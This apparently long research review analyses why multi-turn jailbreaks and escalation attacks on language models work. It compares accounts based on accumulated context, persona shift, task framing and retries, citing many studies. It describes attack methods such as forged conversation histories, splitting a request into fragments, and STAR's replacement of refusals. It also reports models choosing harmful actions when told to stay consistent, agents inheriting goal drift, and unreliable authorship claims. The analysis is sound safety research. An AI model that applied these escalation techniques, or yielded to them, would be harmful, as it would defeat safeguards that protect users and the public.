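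Other tests of unrelated text gave mixed results. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, though the paper gives the final rate as 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused often at every length. Because padding raised refusals in one model and lowered them in another, its effect can't be the general weakening that accumulation predicts.

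These results are hard to apply to conversations because the refusal figures come from prompts with the padding after the task, whereas in an escalation the history comes before the request. Long padding also made the models less capable in general. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so a drop in its refusals doesn't mean that it carried out more harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the added refusals.

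*ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more constructive, includes a small test closer in length to an escalation attack. It measured how often an internal signal associated with refusal crossed a threshold. The signal did so for 93.0% of harmful requests sent on their own, and for 89.5% when the request followed one harmless question on the same subject and the model's answer. If the signal tracks actual refusals, one harmless exchange makes the model only slightly less cautious. But the test used only one earlier exchange, and because it was on the same subject, the drop could come from the topic as easily as from the added length.

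*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how models' earlier replies affect their later ones, describes one way to match the length of two conversation histories. The researchers replaced each earlier reply with a neutral text, and in one version repeated that text until it had as many words as the original. Comparing the short and long replacements isolates the effect of length, and comparing the long replacement with the original isolates the effect of what the model had written. Researchers could study an escalation the same way by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's replies.

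The method also has weaknesses. Two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, and a sentence repeated dozens of times isn't really neutral. Kim and colleagues found that repeating one harmless example throughout the context was followed by high attack success rates on Llama models. Real answers to gardening questions would avoid the repetition.

Such a study would also need many more requests than Li and colleagues used, because any effect of length in short conversations seems to be small. Researchers would need about 550 separate requests in each condition to reliably detect a rise from 12% to 18%.

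## The same attack put into a single message

If escalation works through the model's own earlier answers, an attack that puts all the requests into one message should succeed less often, because the model has not answered anything when it reads the forbidden request. In the detective example, the user would ask about the setting, the suspects and the alibis and request the essay in the same message.

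### Folding a conversation into a list

Ha, Kim and colleagues (*One-Shot is Enough*, 2025) ran this comparison on 537 conversations in which professional red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, had jailbroken a model by hand. They first sent the user's messages one at a time to four models and scored only the last answer. Then they joined only the user's messages into one ordered list, trying three formats, and had each model answer every item in a single reply. GPT-4o judged harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.25 or more counted as a success. That cutoff best matched the verdicts of two human experts.

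| Model | Conversation | One message, average of three formats | One message, best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |

The last column, which Ha and colleagues emphasise, shows a gain of up to 17.5 points from using one message, but it gives the single message three tries per conversation and the original only one. On average over the formats, two models became more vulnerable and two became less so. Ha and colleagues also used two other sets of multi-turn attacks. Across all three sets, success rose in 22 of the 36 combinations of model, format and dataset, fell in 12 and stayed the same in two. Many models therefore became somewhat more vulnerable, and there is no sign that attacks generally become less effective without separate turns.

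The single messages were also much shorter, averaging 1,096 tokens, while the original conversations averaged 2,732, including the model's replies. This is further evidence against context accumulation, though the model's long reply to the list accounts for some of the difference.

The scores aren't fully comparable, however. In the conversations, the judge saw only the final answer, but a reply to a list answers all the questions, and harmful material in any of those answers could push it over the cutoff. On a stricter measure, the share of replies with the maximum harmfulness score, the rate fell in 10 of the 12 combinations on the main dataset. Perhaps a model that has to answer every question in one reply has less room for the last one. The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because the red-teamers wrote their messages in response to one model's answers, and those messages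 couldn't adapt to another's.

A more serious problem for the test is that a model working through a list in order still has its answers to the earlier items in context when it answers the last one. The single message may therefore just be a compressed escalation, without the boundary between turns or the attacker's chance to react. A better test of self-conditioning would give the model the same list and have it answer only the last item. If success dropped sharply, that would mean the earlier answers matter.

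Ha and colleagues also tested the attacks on Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. It let through 66.1% of the conversations but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single messages, depending on the format. The classifier therefore detected the harm more often when the requests were in a single message, but the models were about as compliant with the single messages as with the conversations.

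### Each turn is also another attempt

An attack that works better over several turns may do so because the attacker gets more tries. Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, used a model to disguise forbidden requests and rewrite them whenever the target refused. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. They attribute the gain to gradual steering and suggest that a longer exchange weakens the model's defences.

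But the tool stops as soon as it succeeds, so five turns means up to five chances. If each chance were independent and succeeded 35% of the time, the overall rate would be

1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 88%,

which is slightly more than the attack achieved. On these assumptions, there is no gain left for steering or erosion to explain.

These assumptions favor the retry explanation, though. When Li and colleagues repeated requests to GPT-4o, success rose far less than it would have if the tries had been independent. Tries in Ha and colleagues' results for Llama 3 70B were similarly dependent. Three independent tries at the model's single-format rates would succeed for 94% of the conversations, but taking the best of the three formats for each conversation succeeded for only 70.6%. If Reddy and colleagues' tries were as dependent, retrying alone would fall well short of 86%, and the feedback from earlier turns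 must have helped.

In either case, the model's earlier lapses can't explain much of the gain. The tool stops at the first success, so every success on a later turn follows only failed attempts. The model may have partly complied in some of these, but it refused in many, and according to the persona account those refusals should have made the next answer safer.

The gain from extra turns also depends on how good the first message is. A second version of *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025), published in November, describes a tool that learns from its past successes. It reached a 95% success rate on the same model within six turns, but this was only a 24% improvement over a single turn. The first message alone must therefore have worked on about 71% or 77% of requests, depending on whether the 24% is in percentage points or relative. The gains also shrank at later turns, as they would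 if the attacker were just retrying, since fewer requests are left to succeed.

The scoring in the second version is flawed. It adds up ratings for compliance, persuasiveness and specificity, so a reply the judge marks as a refusal can still count as a success if it is persuasive and specific enough.

### How much of an attack is its budget

*MT-JailBench* measures how much multi-turn attacks depend on extra tries. It tests five published attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests. Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. Then all five were limited to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

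Three of the attacks can restart, switch plans or backtrack many times. Under the tight budget, their success rates fell by 12 to 36 points. The rates of the two escalation attacks, Crescendo and Weng and colleagues' foot-in-the-door attack, changed by between +5 and −7.5 points. Much of the success of some multi-turn attacks therefore comes from trying many alternatives, but escalation attacks seem to rely on this less. But even the tight budget allows retries, and the main comparisons have no single-turn condition, so they can't show what the conversation itself adds.

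The choice of judge mattered even more for the foot-in-the-door attack. With the original settings, its success rate was 71% to 93%, depending on the model, as scored by a judge adapted from the attack's own paper. When three judges had to agree, it was 12% to 25%. Crescendo's rate fell by only 5 to 9 points. Requiring agreement probably excludes some real successes, but the large drop for foot-in-the-door suggests that lenient judging inflated the rates Weng and colleagues reported.

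The benchmark also compared two attack generators. One followed the same general plan every time, with random variation in its wording, and the other used a new plan for each run. After enough runs, the two reached similar success rates. Random variation between retries can therefore produce much of the success that seems to require a clever choice of strategy.

Retries aren't the whole explanation. With budgets and judges held fixed, changing the component that writes the messages affected success more than changing the one that rewords failed messages or the one that decides when to retry. Some attackers write each message after seeing the model's last reply, while others script every message in advance. For the first group, earlier answers may also matter because they show what the model will discuss and which terms it uses. This could make the next message more effective without any change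 in the model's persona.

### Where separate turns do help

Other experiments found a real advantage for separate turns. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Jigsaw Puzzles*, split each harmful request into harmless fragments and had the model put them together and answer the result. They compared three versions of the attack:

- a real conversation, with one fragment per turn
- a single message containing all the fragments
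- a simulated conversation, which is a single message containing a written-out exchange between a user and a model

The model's lines in the simulated version were typical replies from the real conversations. Yang and colleagues tried each of 189 requests five times per model and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the success rate per attempt, so extra attempts can't explain the differences.

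| Model | Single message | Simulated conversation | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 18% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 89% | 87% |

Sending the fragments in separate turns rather than a single message made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, but it raised GPT-4o's rate sixfold. This increase is hard to attribute to earlier lapses, because the attack doesn't escalate and the model's replies before the last turn mostly acknowledge the fragments. A careful assistant could do that without stepping out of character. Yang and colleagues suggest that receiving all the fragments at once tends to trigger the model's safeguards.

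The simulated conversations test whether it matters who wrote the earlier answers. For GPT-4o mini, replies quoted inside the user's message worked as well as real ones, which fits task framing better than the persona account. For GPT-4o, the quoted replies hardly helped. The persona account predicts that answers in the assistant's own turns have more effect, but only for answers that reveal something about the character, and an acknowledgement reveals very little. GPT-4o may check the latest user message more closely than earlier ones, and in both single-message versions that message contains every fragment.

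*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of attacks using a single judge, with one attack attempt per request and usually no more than five turns. On average across three open models and three sets of requests, the single-turn methods succeeded 20% to 41% of the time. Multi-turn methods that follow a preset procedure succeeded about as often, at 22% to 38%.

The averages don't show a large difference on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Single-turn methods succeeded on only 2% to 5% of requests, while attackers trained for multi-turn conversations succeeded on 61% to 86%. One of the single-turn methods also used a trained attacker, so training alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. For this model at least, a conversation seems to give an attacker an advantage that a single message doesn't.

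He and colleagues then tested which earlier exchanges the successful attacks depended on. They removed one exchange at a time and had the model answer the final message again. For 47.1% of the removed exchanges, the new answer was no longer harmful. The original success may not have depended on those exchanges, though, because the model's answers also vary from one run to the next. If a conversation succeeds half the time and researchers keep only the runs that succeeded, half of these will fail on a second run even with nothing removed. The study needed a control that regenerated the last answer with the full history. Even with that control, the test couldn't separate the effect of the attacker's framing from the model's self-conditioning, because each removal takes out both a question and its answer.

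### What equal success can mean

If an attack works equally well as a conversation and as a single message, the earlier turns aren't necessary for it to succeed, but they may still have an effect when they are present. In the detective example, the success rates could match even if the conversation works because the chatbot has gradually become less discreet and the single message works because it looks like a set of exam questions.

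If the two formats work for different reasons, they might succeed on different requests. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They disguised harmful requests with a substitution code and sent the same text either as one message or in pieces over several turns. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, but the successes often came from different prompts. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message and none only as a conversation.

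Comprehension accounts for some of this, because the weaker models often failed to decode the request. Chance may account for a lot of the rest. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each format, and the percentages for Claude 3 Opus match 12 successful prompts, of which five worked only in one format and one worked only in the other. If every prompt had a two-in-three chance of working in each format, half of those that worked at least once would be expected to work in only one format, which is the same share as for Claude 3 Opus. The five-to-one split between the formats is more suggestive, but it could easily be luck. Researchers would need to run each prompt many times in both formats to know whether the mechanisms differ.

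Successful single-message attacks count against the narrower claim that a model must have lapsed on earlier turns before its persona can shift. They aren't evidence against the persona account in general, because a message can suggest a character without any earlier turns. The many-shot attacks that the persona account explains fit in a single prompt, and Wolf and colleagues' first theorem concerns a single prompt.

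In 92 of Ha and colleagues' conversations, the attacker explicitly assigned the model a personality. Of these, 68 scored high for harmfulness both as a conversation and as a single message, and only four dropped from a high score to zero when the conversation became one message. These cases show that an attack can put a character into the context with its first message, before the model has written anything. They can't show that gradual escalation also changes the persona, because an instruction to play a character is much blunter.

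## Editing or forging the conversation history

The test by He and colleagues removed each question together with its answer, but researchers can make finer edits while keeping the final request word for word. They can reorder the earlier turns, replace an answer with a refusal, or insert an answer the model never gave. If the final reply changes by more than the random variation between runs, the edit caused the change.

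### Removing and reordering earlier turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made several such edits in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who wrote the survey *SoK*.) Their tool, STAR, gives the model a professional role at the start and adapts its messages to the model's replies. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success. On a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, the attack success rate (ASR) was 94%.

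They then removed the accumulated history, so that each message reached Llama 3 8B as if it were the first. This lowered the rate by 25.5 points. They conclude that the failures fundamentally depend on history building up from turn to turn. But a drop of that size from 94% would leave a rate of about 68%, so the tool would still succeed on about two requests in three without any history. The role, the rewording of the request and the repeated tries would account for those successes. Removing the role instead lowered the rate by 17.8 points.

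In a second set of tests, Li and colleagues kept the final request fixed and altered the history before it:

- Shuffling the earlier turns, averaged over three random orders, lowered compliance substantially, although the text was the same.
- Cutting each turn to 30% or 50% of its length also lowered it.
- Keeping only the last two turns gave lower compliance than keeping only the last one.

Shuffling doesn't change the length of the history, so context accumulation can't explain its effect, and neither can the simple Waluigi calculation, in which order makes no difference. Task framing explains it more easily. In the detective example, a conversation that covers the last chapter's alibis before mentioning the setting no longer reads like a student working through a novel.

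The result for the last two turns is also hard to explain if compliant answers simply add up, since two should have at least as much effect as one. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle turns act as noise once the opening that set the scene is gone. Task framing predicts roughly this, because the middle of a story makes little sense without its beginning.

The tool had adapted each conversation to the model as it went along, so almost any edit might weaken the attack. Li and colleagues did not include a neutral edit for comparison, such as rephrasing a turn without changing its meaning, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the order of the turns and how much from editing a tailored conversation at all.

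### Replacing only the model's answers

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* separates the effect of the model's answers from that of the user's questions, but on harmless tasks such as mathematics, coding and database queries. The user reveals each task piece by piece. When neutral text replaced the model's earlier replies, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations with five models.

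On a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with replacements as long as the original replies. The effect therefore depended on what the model had written and almost not at all on length. This is good evidence of self-conditioning, but the direction varied. Removing the model's earlier answers lowered scores by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.133 on coding tasks, but raised them by 0.223 on function-calling tasks.

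The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements made no difference. Some of these improvements are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect on all three runs, even with the models set to minimise randomness.

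*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which analyses real conversations, similarly found that models often answer about as well without their earlier replies. In multi-turn mathematics, removing those replies partly restored performance. Evidently, a premature wrong answer can mislead a model for the rest of a conversation. This involves no change of character, so the influence of early answers in an escalation attack isn't by itself a sign of a persona shift.

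### Refusals carry over too

Li and colleagues also inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history. Compliance with the final request fell wherever they placed it, and fell more when the refusal came later. Replacing the first turn with a firm refusal also had a strong effect, though this edit removes the original opening too. The inserted refusals made the history longer, so if accumulation drove compliance, compliance should not have dropped.

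Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, measured the effect in both directions. They picked 50 real questions from a cybersecurity forum that could serve either a defender or an attacker. They sent each one to eight models directly, and then again after a forged history in which the assistant had twice refused, or twice answered, the same question.

The models complied with 75.3% of the direct requests, 57.8% of those after forged refusals and 81.0% of those after forged acceptances. The refusals therefore lowered compliance by 17.5 points, while the acceptances raised it by 5.7. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since a rate of 75% has more room to fall than to rise. Comparing odds removes most of that problem, and the refusals still had the larger effect, dividing the odds of compliance by about 2.2 while the acceptances multiplied them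 by about 1.4.

So self-conditioning works in both directions, and in this experiment it was stronger towards refusal. A ratchet towards bad behaviour would require it to be stronger towards compliance. The experiment isn't a direct test of the Waluigi argument, though, because a good assistant might reasonably answer or decline an ambiguous question, so neither forged answer is a lapse or much evidence about the assistant's character. The figures measure the model's general tendency to follow earlier answers in the conversation.

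Forged precedent has a limited effect. On questions with a clearly legitimate purpose, the models complied 397 times out of 400 even after forged refusals. If two refusals had turned the assistant into a generally overcautious character, it should have refused more of these questions. Precedent seems to matter mostly in cases that were already close.

In a smaller test with 20 questions, Yang and colleagues added a history in which the assistant had accepted an unrelated request. Compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after an unrelated acceptance and 77% after an acceptance of the same question. This comparison has no condition without a history, so the gap between 42% and 68% might mean that any acceptance makes a model more willing, or it could equally come entirely from refusals making it less willing.

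*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) used examples of compliance in the prompt to weaken refusals and examples of refusal to strengthen them. A much larger difference appears in a study that Jordan cites, in which attackers tested models in several languages. Attack success there fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations whose first reply was a refusal. This comparison is observational, so the selection trap could account for much of the drop.

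### When a refusal makes the next answer easier

In Jordan's own results, the effect of a refusal depends on what the model refused. After the models refused the extreme request, compliance with the milder request moved in opposite directions for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the other seven models, it rose from 6.5% to 32.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 20.3% to 37.0% for Sonnet 5 and from 3.7% to 17.3% for Opus 4.8. It fell from 29.8% to 13.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining two showed no clear change.

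Jordan's results may differ from Yang and colleagues' because of what the models had refused. Yang and colleagues forged refusals of the exact question that followed, so answering it would contradict the record, whereas Jordan's models had refused something larger. As a check, Jordan also had the models refuse a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models complied less after that than after refusing a larger version of the request that followed.

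A refusal in the conversation history raised compliance in four models, and its effect depended on its topic. This is not what we would expect if a refusal were mainly evidence of a cautious character. Jordan's idea that a model continues the policy of its last answer explains more of the pattern, but not why models from different companies react so differently.

Gradual approaches can also reduce compliance. Yang and colleagues wrote dialogues that moved from an explanation to an assessment of feasibility and then to a limited demonstration, before asking for another version. Compliance was 57.2%, compared with 74.2% when they asked directly, and it fell in six of the eight models. Even for clearly legitimate questions, successes fell from 199 to 180 out of 200.

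Of the replies that switched from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of the replies that stayed compliant. The sequence of questions may have indicated to the models where the conversation was heading, in which case task framing worked against the user. But the comparison is less controlled than the one with forged refusals, because the last message was a request for a new version instead of a repeat of the original question.

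### How editing the record creates one-way progress

Li and colleagues designed STAR around the fact that refusals reinforce themselves. When the model refuses or gives only a guarded answer, the tool replaces that reply in the history with a harmless stand-in. It keeps answers that comply at least weakly. If a reply scores lower than the previous one, the tool can also try other messages before updating the history. Li and colleagues write that these mechanisms are meant to encourage "near-monotonic progression", so the steady progress in their conversations is partly a product of the method.

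A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of complying. Each compliant answer in its history raises the chance on the next turn by ten points, and each refusal lowers it by ten. These changes are equal in size, so the model has no ratchet. Over many five-turn conversations, the average chance of compliance stays at 50%, because as many drift towards refusal as towards compliance.

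If a tool replaces every refusal with a neutral sentence that has no influence, the chance of compliance can only rise, and it averages 81% after five turns.

In the earlier calculation about backtracking in Crescendo, the model's behaviour never changed and only the transcript was misleading. Here the edited history does make the model more compliant, but the movement is one-way because the tool lets compliant answers accumulate but not refusals. An attacker who can rewrite the history therefore gets a ratchet even from a model that shifts as easily toward refusal as toward compliance, while an ordinary user doesn't, because the model's refusals stay in the conversation.

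### An abrupt crossing inside Llama 3 8B

Li and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. Another group had earlier found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activity that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Suppressing it stops the model from refusing. The projection onto the refusal direction measures how strongly the pattern is present.

In the model's last layer, the projection was 2.35 for the blunt harmful request, and 0.13, 0.08 and −0.008 after the first, second and third turns of the STAR conversation. About 94% of the total fall came with the first turn. Li and colleagues describe this as a single jump across the boundary between refusing and complying, followed by small steps on the complying side, and write that a safety failure doesn't require gradual erosion.

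A jump this early is hard to reconcile with the idea that small lapses wear down a model's character, because by the first turn the model has little or no earlier compliance to learn from. The jump more likely comes from the opening message, which assigns a role and rewords the request. The blunt request and the opening message also differ in both wording and setting, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two. If the rewording makes the request look acceptable, the refusal signal should be low whatever character the model is playing.

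The small steps after the jump say little about self-conditioning either, because each turn contains a different message, as in Weng and colleagues' measurements.

Another of the paper's measurements comes closer to the persona account. Li and colleagues used mutual information to estimate how well the model's activity at each word predicts whether it will comply. The estimate peaked at the names and professional titles in the assigned role. They interpret these as anchors that switch the model from following its safety training to staying in character.

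This could well be a change of persona, but the attacker makes it in one message, before the model has lapsed. The role also supplies a professional reason for asking, so the persona and the task framing change together. The measurement can't separate the two changes because it tracks what the model will do, not which character it is playing or how it interprets the request.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues offer a Bayesian reading of their results, in which safety training sets the starting weight of each hypothesis. In this reading, an abrupt crossing happens when one hypothesis comes to outweigh the others. They note that this doesn't mean language models literally carry out Bayesian inference. Unlike Arora and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues, they don't fit a formula to their data.

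The hypotheses in this account are "refusal-aligned" and "task-compliant interpretations", which could describe the request as easily as the assistant. Reading them as hypotheses about the assistant's persona also fits poorly with the paper's own shuffling test. To explain the drop after shuffling, the account would need the evidence in one turn to depend on the turns before it, which is more natural if the model is following a story than if it is counting a character's good and bad deeds.

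### Three forged harmful acts

STAR conversations combine a role, a story and the model's own answers. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) uses a much simpler design, with 100 invented scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and academic integrity. In one, a student has joined a chat that trades leaked exam papers, bought a set and used it to plan revision. The model is given these three acts as its own history and then chooses one of four options. Two are safe, such as telling the instructor. The two harmful options are to continue the misconduct or make it worse.

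Each of 17 models faced every scenario under two sets of instructions. The neutral instructions were to choose an action. The other set added one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. The table shows how often some of the models chose a harmful act.

| Model | Neutral instruction | Told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
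| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

Four of the strongest models ignored a history of three harmful acts when the instruction was neutral, but nearly always continued the pattern when told to be consistent. The instruction to be consistent rarely led to harmful choices without the harmful history. When the three earlier acts were harmless, 16 of the 17 models given that instruction made harmful choices at most 7% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 8% of the time.

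Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the main exceptions, because they often continued the harmful course without being told to. Part of this was a preference for certain positions in the list of options. When Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options, Gemini's rate under the neutral instruction dropped from 76% to 47%, and DeepSeek's from 48% to 42%. Gemini's 47% is still far above its 4% rate with a harmless history and the instruction to be consistent, so the harmful acts probably influenced it.

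The smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly resisted the added sentence. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that larger models' skill at picking up patterns from their context also makes them better at extending harmful ones. If so, the larger models' behaviour reflects how well they follow instructions and examples, and doesn't imply a weaker attachment to their assistant persona.

### How many harmful acts it takes

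Rodríguez Salgado also varied the number of harmful acts among the three, always with the instruction to stay consistent. One harmful act raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 4% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and both DeepSeek models reached at least 72% after one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at 44% after one and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and rose to 76% after two.

With the invented numbers from the Waluigi example, one lapse and two good turns multiply the odds of a bad character by 300 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 147, which raises its weight from 1% to roughly 60%. Gemini's behaviour looks like this but more extreme. GPT-5.5's looks more like a majority vote, in which one harmful act counts for little until there is a second. The instruction to be "consistent with the history" is also vague when the history is mixed, so the models may differ in how they interpret it rather than in what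 they infer about a character.

The harmful acts always came last, so a model that simply continued the most recent act would score the same as one that treated a single harmful act as decisive. No scenario tested recovery by placing good acts after a bad one.

The exact rates are uncertain. With three harmful acts, Opus 4.7 chose harm 91% of the time in the main test and about 70% in this one, while GPT-5.4 mini chose it 22% and 5% of the time. Rodríguez Salgado ran each scenario once per condition, so differences of ten or twenty points between models shouldn't carry much weight. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the jump from 0% to over 90%.

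### Does one bad act reveal the character?

The neutral condition counts against the claim that a lapse is strong evidence of a bad character. With the figures from the Waluigi example, three lapses would make the bad character almost certain. That character lapses on 30% of its turns, so it would choose harm in about 30 of the 100 scenarios, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each chose harm in none of them.

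These zeros limit how much the acts could have counted. A model with a true rate above about 3% would rarely score zero out of 100. If the character lapses 30% of the time, a rate of at most 3% gives it a weight of at most 10%. If that weight started at 1%, the three acts together can have multiplied the character's odds by at most 11 (about 2.2 each), whereas the example assumed a factor of 300.

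The history was a short summary inside the user's message, and on the persona account this should affect the model less than text in the assistant's own turns. So the low figure of 2.2 may apply only to lapses that a user describes. Even so, the test shows that a model can read a record of misconduct attributed to it and behave as if its character were unaffected.

The instruction to be consistent doesn't support the claim, because a compliant assistant could cause harm by following it without believing that it is a bad character. The scores fit that interpretation. Rodríguez Salgado gave 7 points for continuing the misconduct, 10 for making it worse and negative points for the safe options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harm every time and averaged 7.6, so it escalated in 20 scenarios and continued the misconduct in the other 80. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 4.6 escalated in five scenarios, GPT-5.5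 in eight or twelve, and Opus 4.7 in between 12 and 24.

The models were instructed to continue. Escalating is closer to what a villain would do, and in most scenarios the models didn't escalate. The exceptions include a scenario about a student who had manipulated survey data, in which nine of the 17 models chose to backdate a document so that the manipulation would look planned.

The experiment also has limits that affect how far it applies to escalation attacks. The models named an action but never carried one out or saw its consequences. Rodríguez Salgado also switched off the models' reasoning where the provider allowed it, which may matter a lot for a task that depends on noticing that an instruction leads to harm. The models chose from a list and never had to produce forbidden content, and choosing a harmful option may involve different training from refusing a request.

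### Forged lapses and a model's own

All of these experiments rely on the assumption that a forged history affects a model as its own history would. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written text in their turns. They asked about trivial preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way. Then they planted an answer or reasoning in favour of the other option.

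When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the planted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the researchers put it, and it never denied writing text that it had written. Models also sometimes resisted planted text without identifying it as foreign. When the researchers forged a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the forged answer as its own. With planted reasoning, it returned to its usual preference in nearly half of all cases.

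The model therefore sometimes returns to its normal answer after an out-of-character statement. However, preferences about games are very different from safety rules. They may also be firmer than most preferences, because the researchers chose questions that had stable answers.

A more relevant test used forged turns that described seriously harmful acts by the assistant. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these histories. Wang and colleagues note that they had no genuine histories of this kind for comparison, so some of these denials may mean "I wouldn't do that" rather than "I didn't write that". Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, also disowned most of its own successful coding work, so its answers about authorship are unreliable.

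If models can treat forged lapses as not their own, experiments with forged histories may understate the effect of real ones. But models rarely mention a forgery unprompted. When Wang and colleagues simply asked them to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested actions instead of descriptions. AI agents managed a simulated investment fund over many steps, with orders to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. The researchers scored drift from 0, when all the money was in shares that served the goal, to 1, when none was. When left to run on their own for 30 steps, all the models except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near 0.

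The researchers then had other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued its drift. Models with reasoning switched on generally resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across all the tests. As with the conversations that Weng and colleagues moved between models, the history influenced a model that hadn't produced it.

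Some of the drift came from inaction rather than a change of goal. In a related test, many models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones their predecessor had bought. A model could therefore look as if it had adopted the old goal when it had only neglected to undo its effects. An escalation attack is similar in that the model's earlier answers leave usable material in the conversation even if its attitude hasn't changed.

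Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet 4.5 switched reliably when it could reason briefly before acting. The models that failed to switch were continuing an established pattern, not learning from a lapse, because pursuing profit had been the correct behaviour in the first 15 steps.

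## Long conversations and attempts to undo the shift

Attack studies usually end each conversation at the first success, so they rarely show whether a model that complies once will keep complying. In *ADVERSA*, for instance, a conversation stopped once the judges agreed that the model had fully complied. A few researchers have continued past that point or tried to undo the effect of earlier turns.

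### Fifty replies to a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models in conversations of up to 51 replies. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe, including those after the first unsafe one.

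Salmani and Lewis branched their short conversations. The model wrote two replies at each turn, and the copy playing the user wrote two follow-ups to each, until every path contained six replies. They built ten of these trees for each model and goal. They also ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and goal, without branching. The table gives the share of safe replies.

| Model | Goal | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
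|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began at about the second reply and slowed after the sixth. The starting rates are uncertain. They are the same in both experiments and all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each comes from only 20 replies, two from each tree. If 17 of 20 replies are safe, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The later rates come from many more replies, so this uncertainty doesn't cast doubt on the decline.

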